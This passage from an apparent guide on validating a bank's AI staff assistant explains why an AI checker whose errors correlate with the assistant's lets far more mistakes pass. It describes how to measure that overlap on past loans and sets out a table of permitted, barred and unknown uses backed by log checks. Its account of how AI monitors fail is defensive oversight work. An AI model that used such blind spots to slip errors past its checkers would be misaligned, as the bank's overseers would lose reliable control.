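If the checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many errors pass as with independent checkers. The bank also sees only half as many disagreements, which managers could mistake for good news. Adding more copies of the checker may not help. If the model assumes "debt" excludes leases when the loan agreement includes them, ten copies could all make the same mistake.

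A different vendor's model may share fewer errors with the assistant, but developers train on similar text, so the bank should measure the overlap. It can run the assistant and the checker on 1,000 past loans with known answers. If the assistant gets 50 wrong and the checker misses two or three of those, their errors are roughly independent. If the checker misses 26, the bank needs a check that works differently, such as ordinary software to recalculate the ratio of debt to earnings and a person to read the clause on leases. If the checker runs on the same foundation model as the assistant, the bank should also list the checker in that model's inventory entry.

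AI checkers are still useful for large, repetitive jobs, such as rerunning 1,000 complaints after an update. Some checks don't need AI. For example, a few lines of code could have found the mismatch between 0.766 and 0.823. An AI checker has no authority in the bank, so its objection matters only if the bank requires a named person to answer it.

### Findings short of approval

A validator who can't approve the staff assistant as a whole can still approve or bar individual uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally can't list the dangerous scenarios for agentic AI in advance. They can't generally list all the assistant's uses in advance either, so a list of permitted and barred uses will always be incomplete. The validator should therefore add a third category for untested uses.

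| Finding | Use | Evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Birthday messages | The user can see any mistake | None |
| Permitted until 30 June | Checking a manufacturer's debt limit with the tested form | 2 errors in 300 past cases | The officer opens the pages that the form cites |
| Barred | The same check on an agreement with amendments | The assistant overlooked 9 of 20 amendments | The developers may ask for a new test once the search reaches amendments |
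| Unknown | Checking a property loan against the value of the buildings | None | No decision may depend on it before a test |
| Unknown | The 4 percent of sampled requests that fit no listed use | None | The same, and the validator samples again next month |

Barred uses are worth distinguishing from unknown ones. The validator has evidence that the assistant fails on amended agreements, so an officer who asks for an exception should expect a refusal. Nobody has evidence either way about property loans. A department that wants to use the assistant for them can offer specialists to help test it. Without a default rule for unknown uses, employees may assume that any use not barred is allowed.

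The finding, including the 4 percent figure, should go to the executive responsible for the assistant. Under the 2011 cover letter, senior management should be "fully informed" of a model's limitations when the bank can't use its normal validation tools, and restrictions on use are among the possible responses. A month after the ban on uploading amended agreements, the validator can search the logs for them. If officers are still uploading them, the ban hasn't stopped them and the developers need to block those uploads.

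JPMorgan's reviewers could have written a finding of this kind in an afternoon. They could have let the office run the new VaR model alongside the old one, barred it from using the new results to measure compliance with the limit, and noted that they did not know why the VaR had halved. The OCC told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that if the bank had not hurried the approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk.
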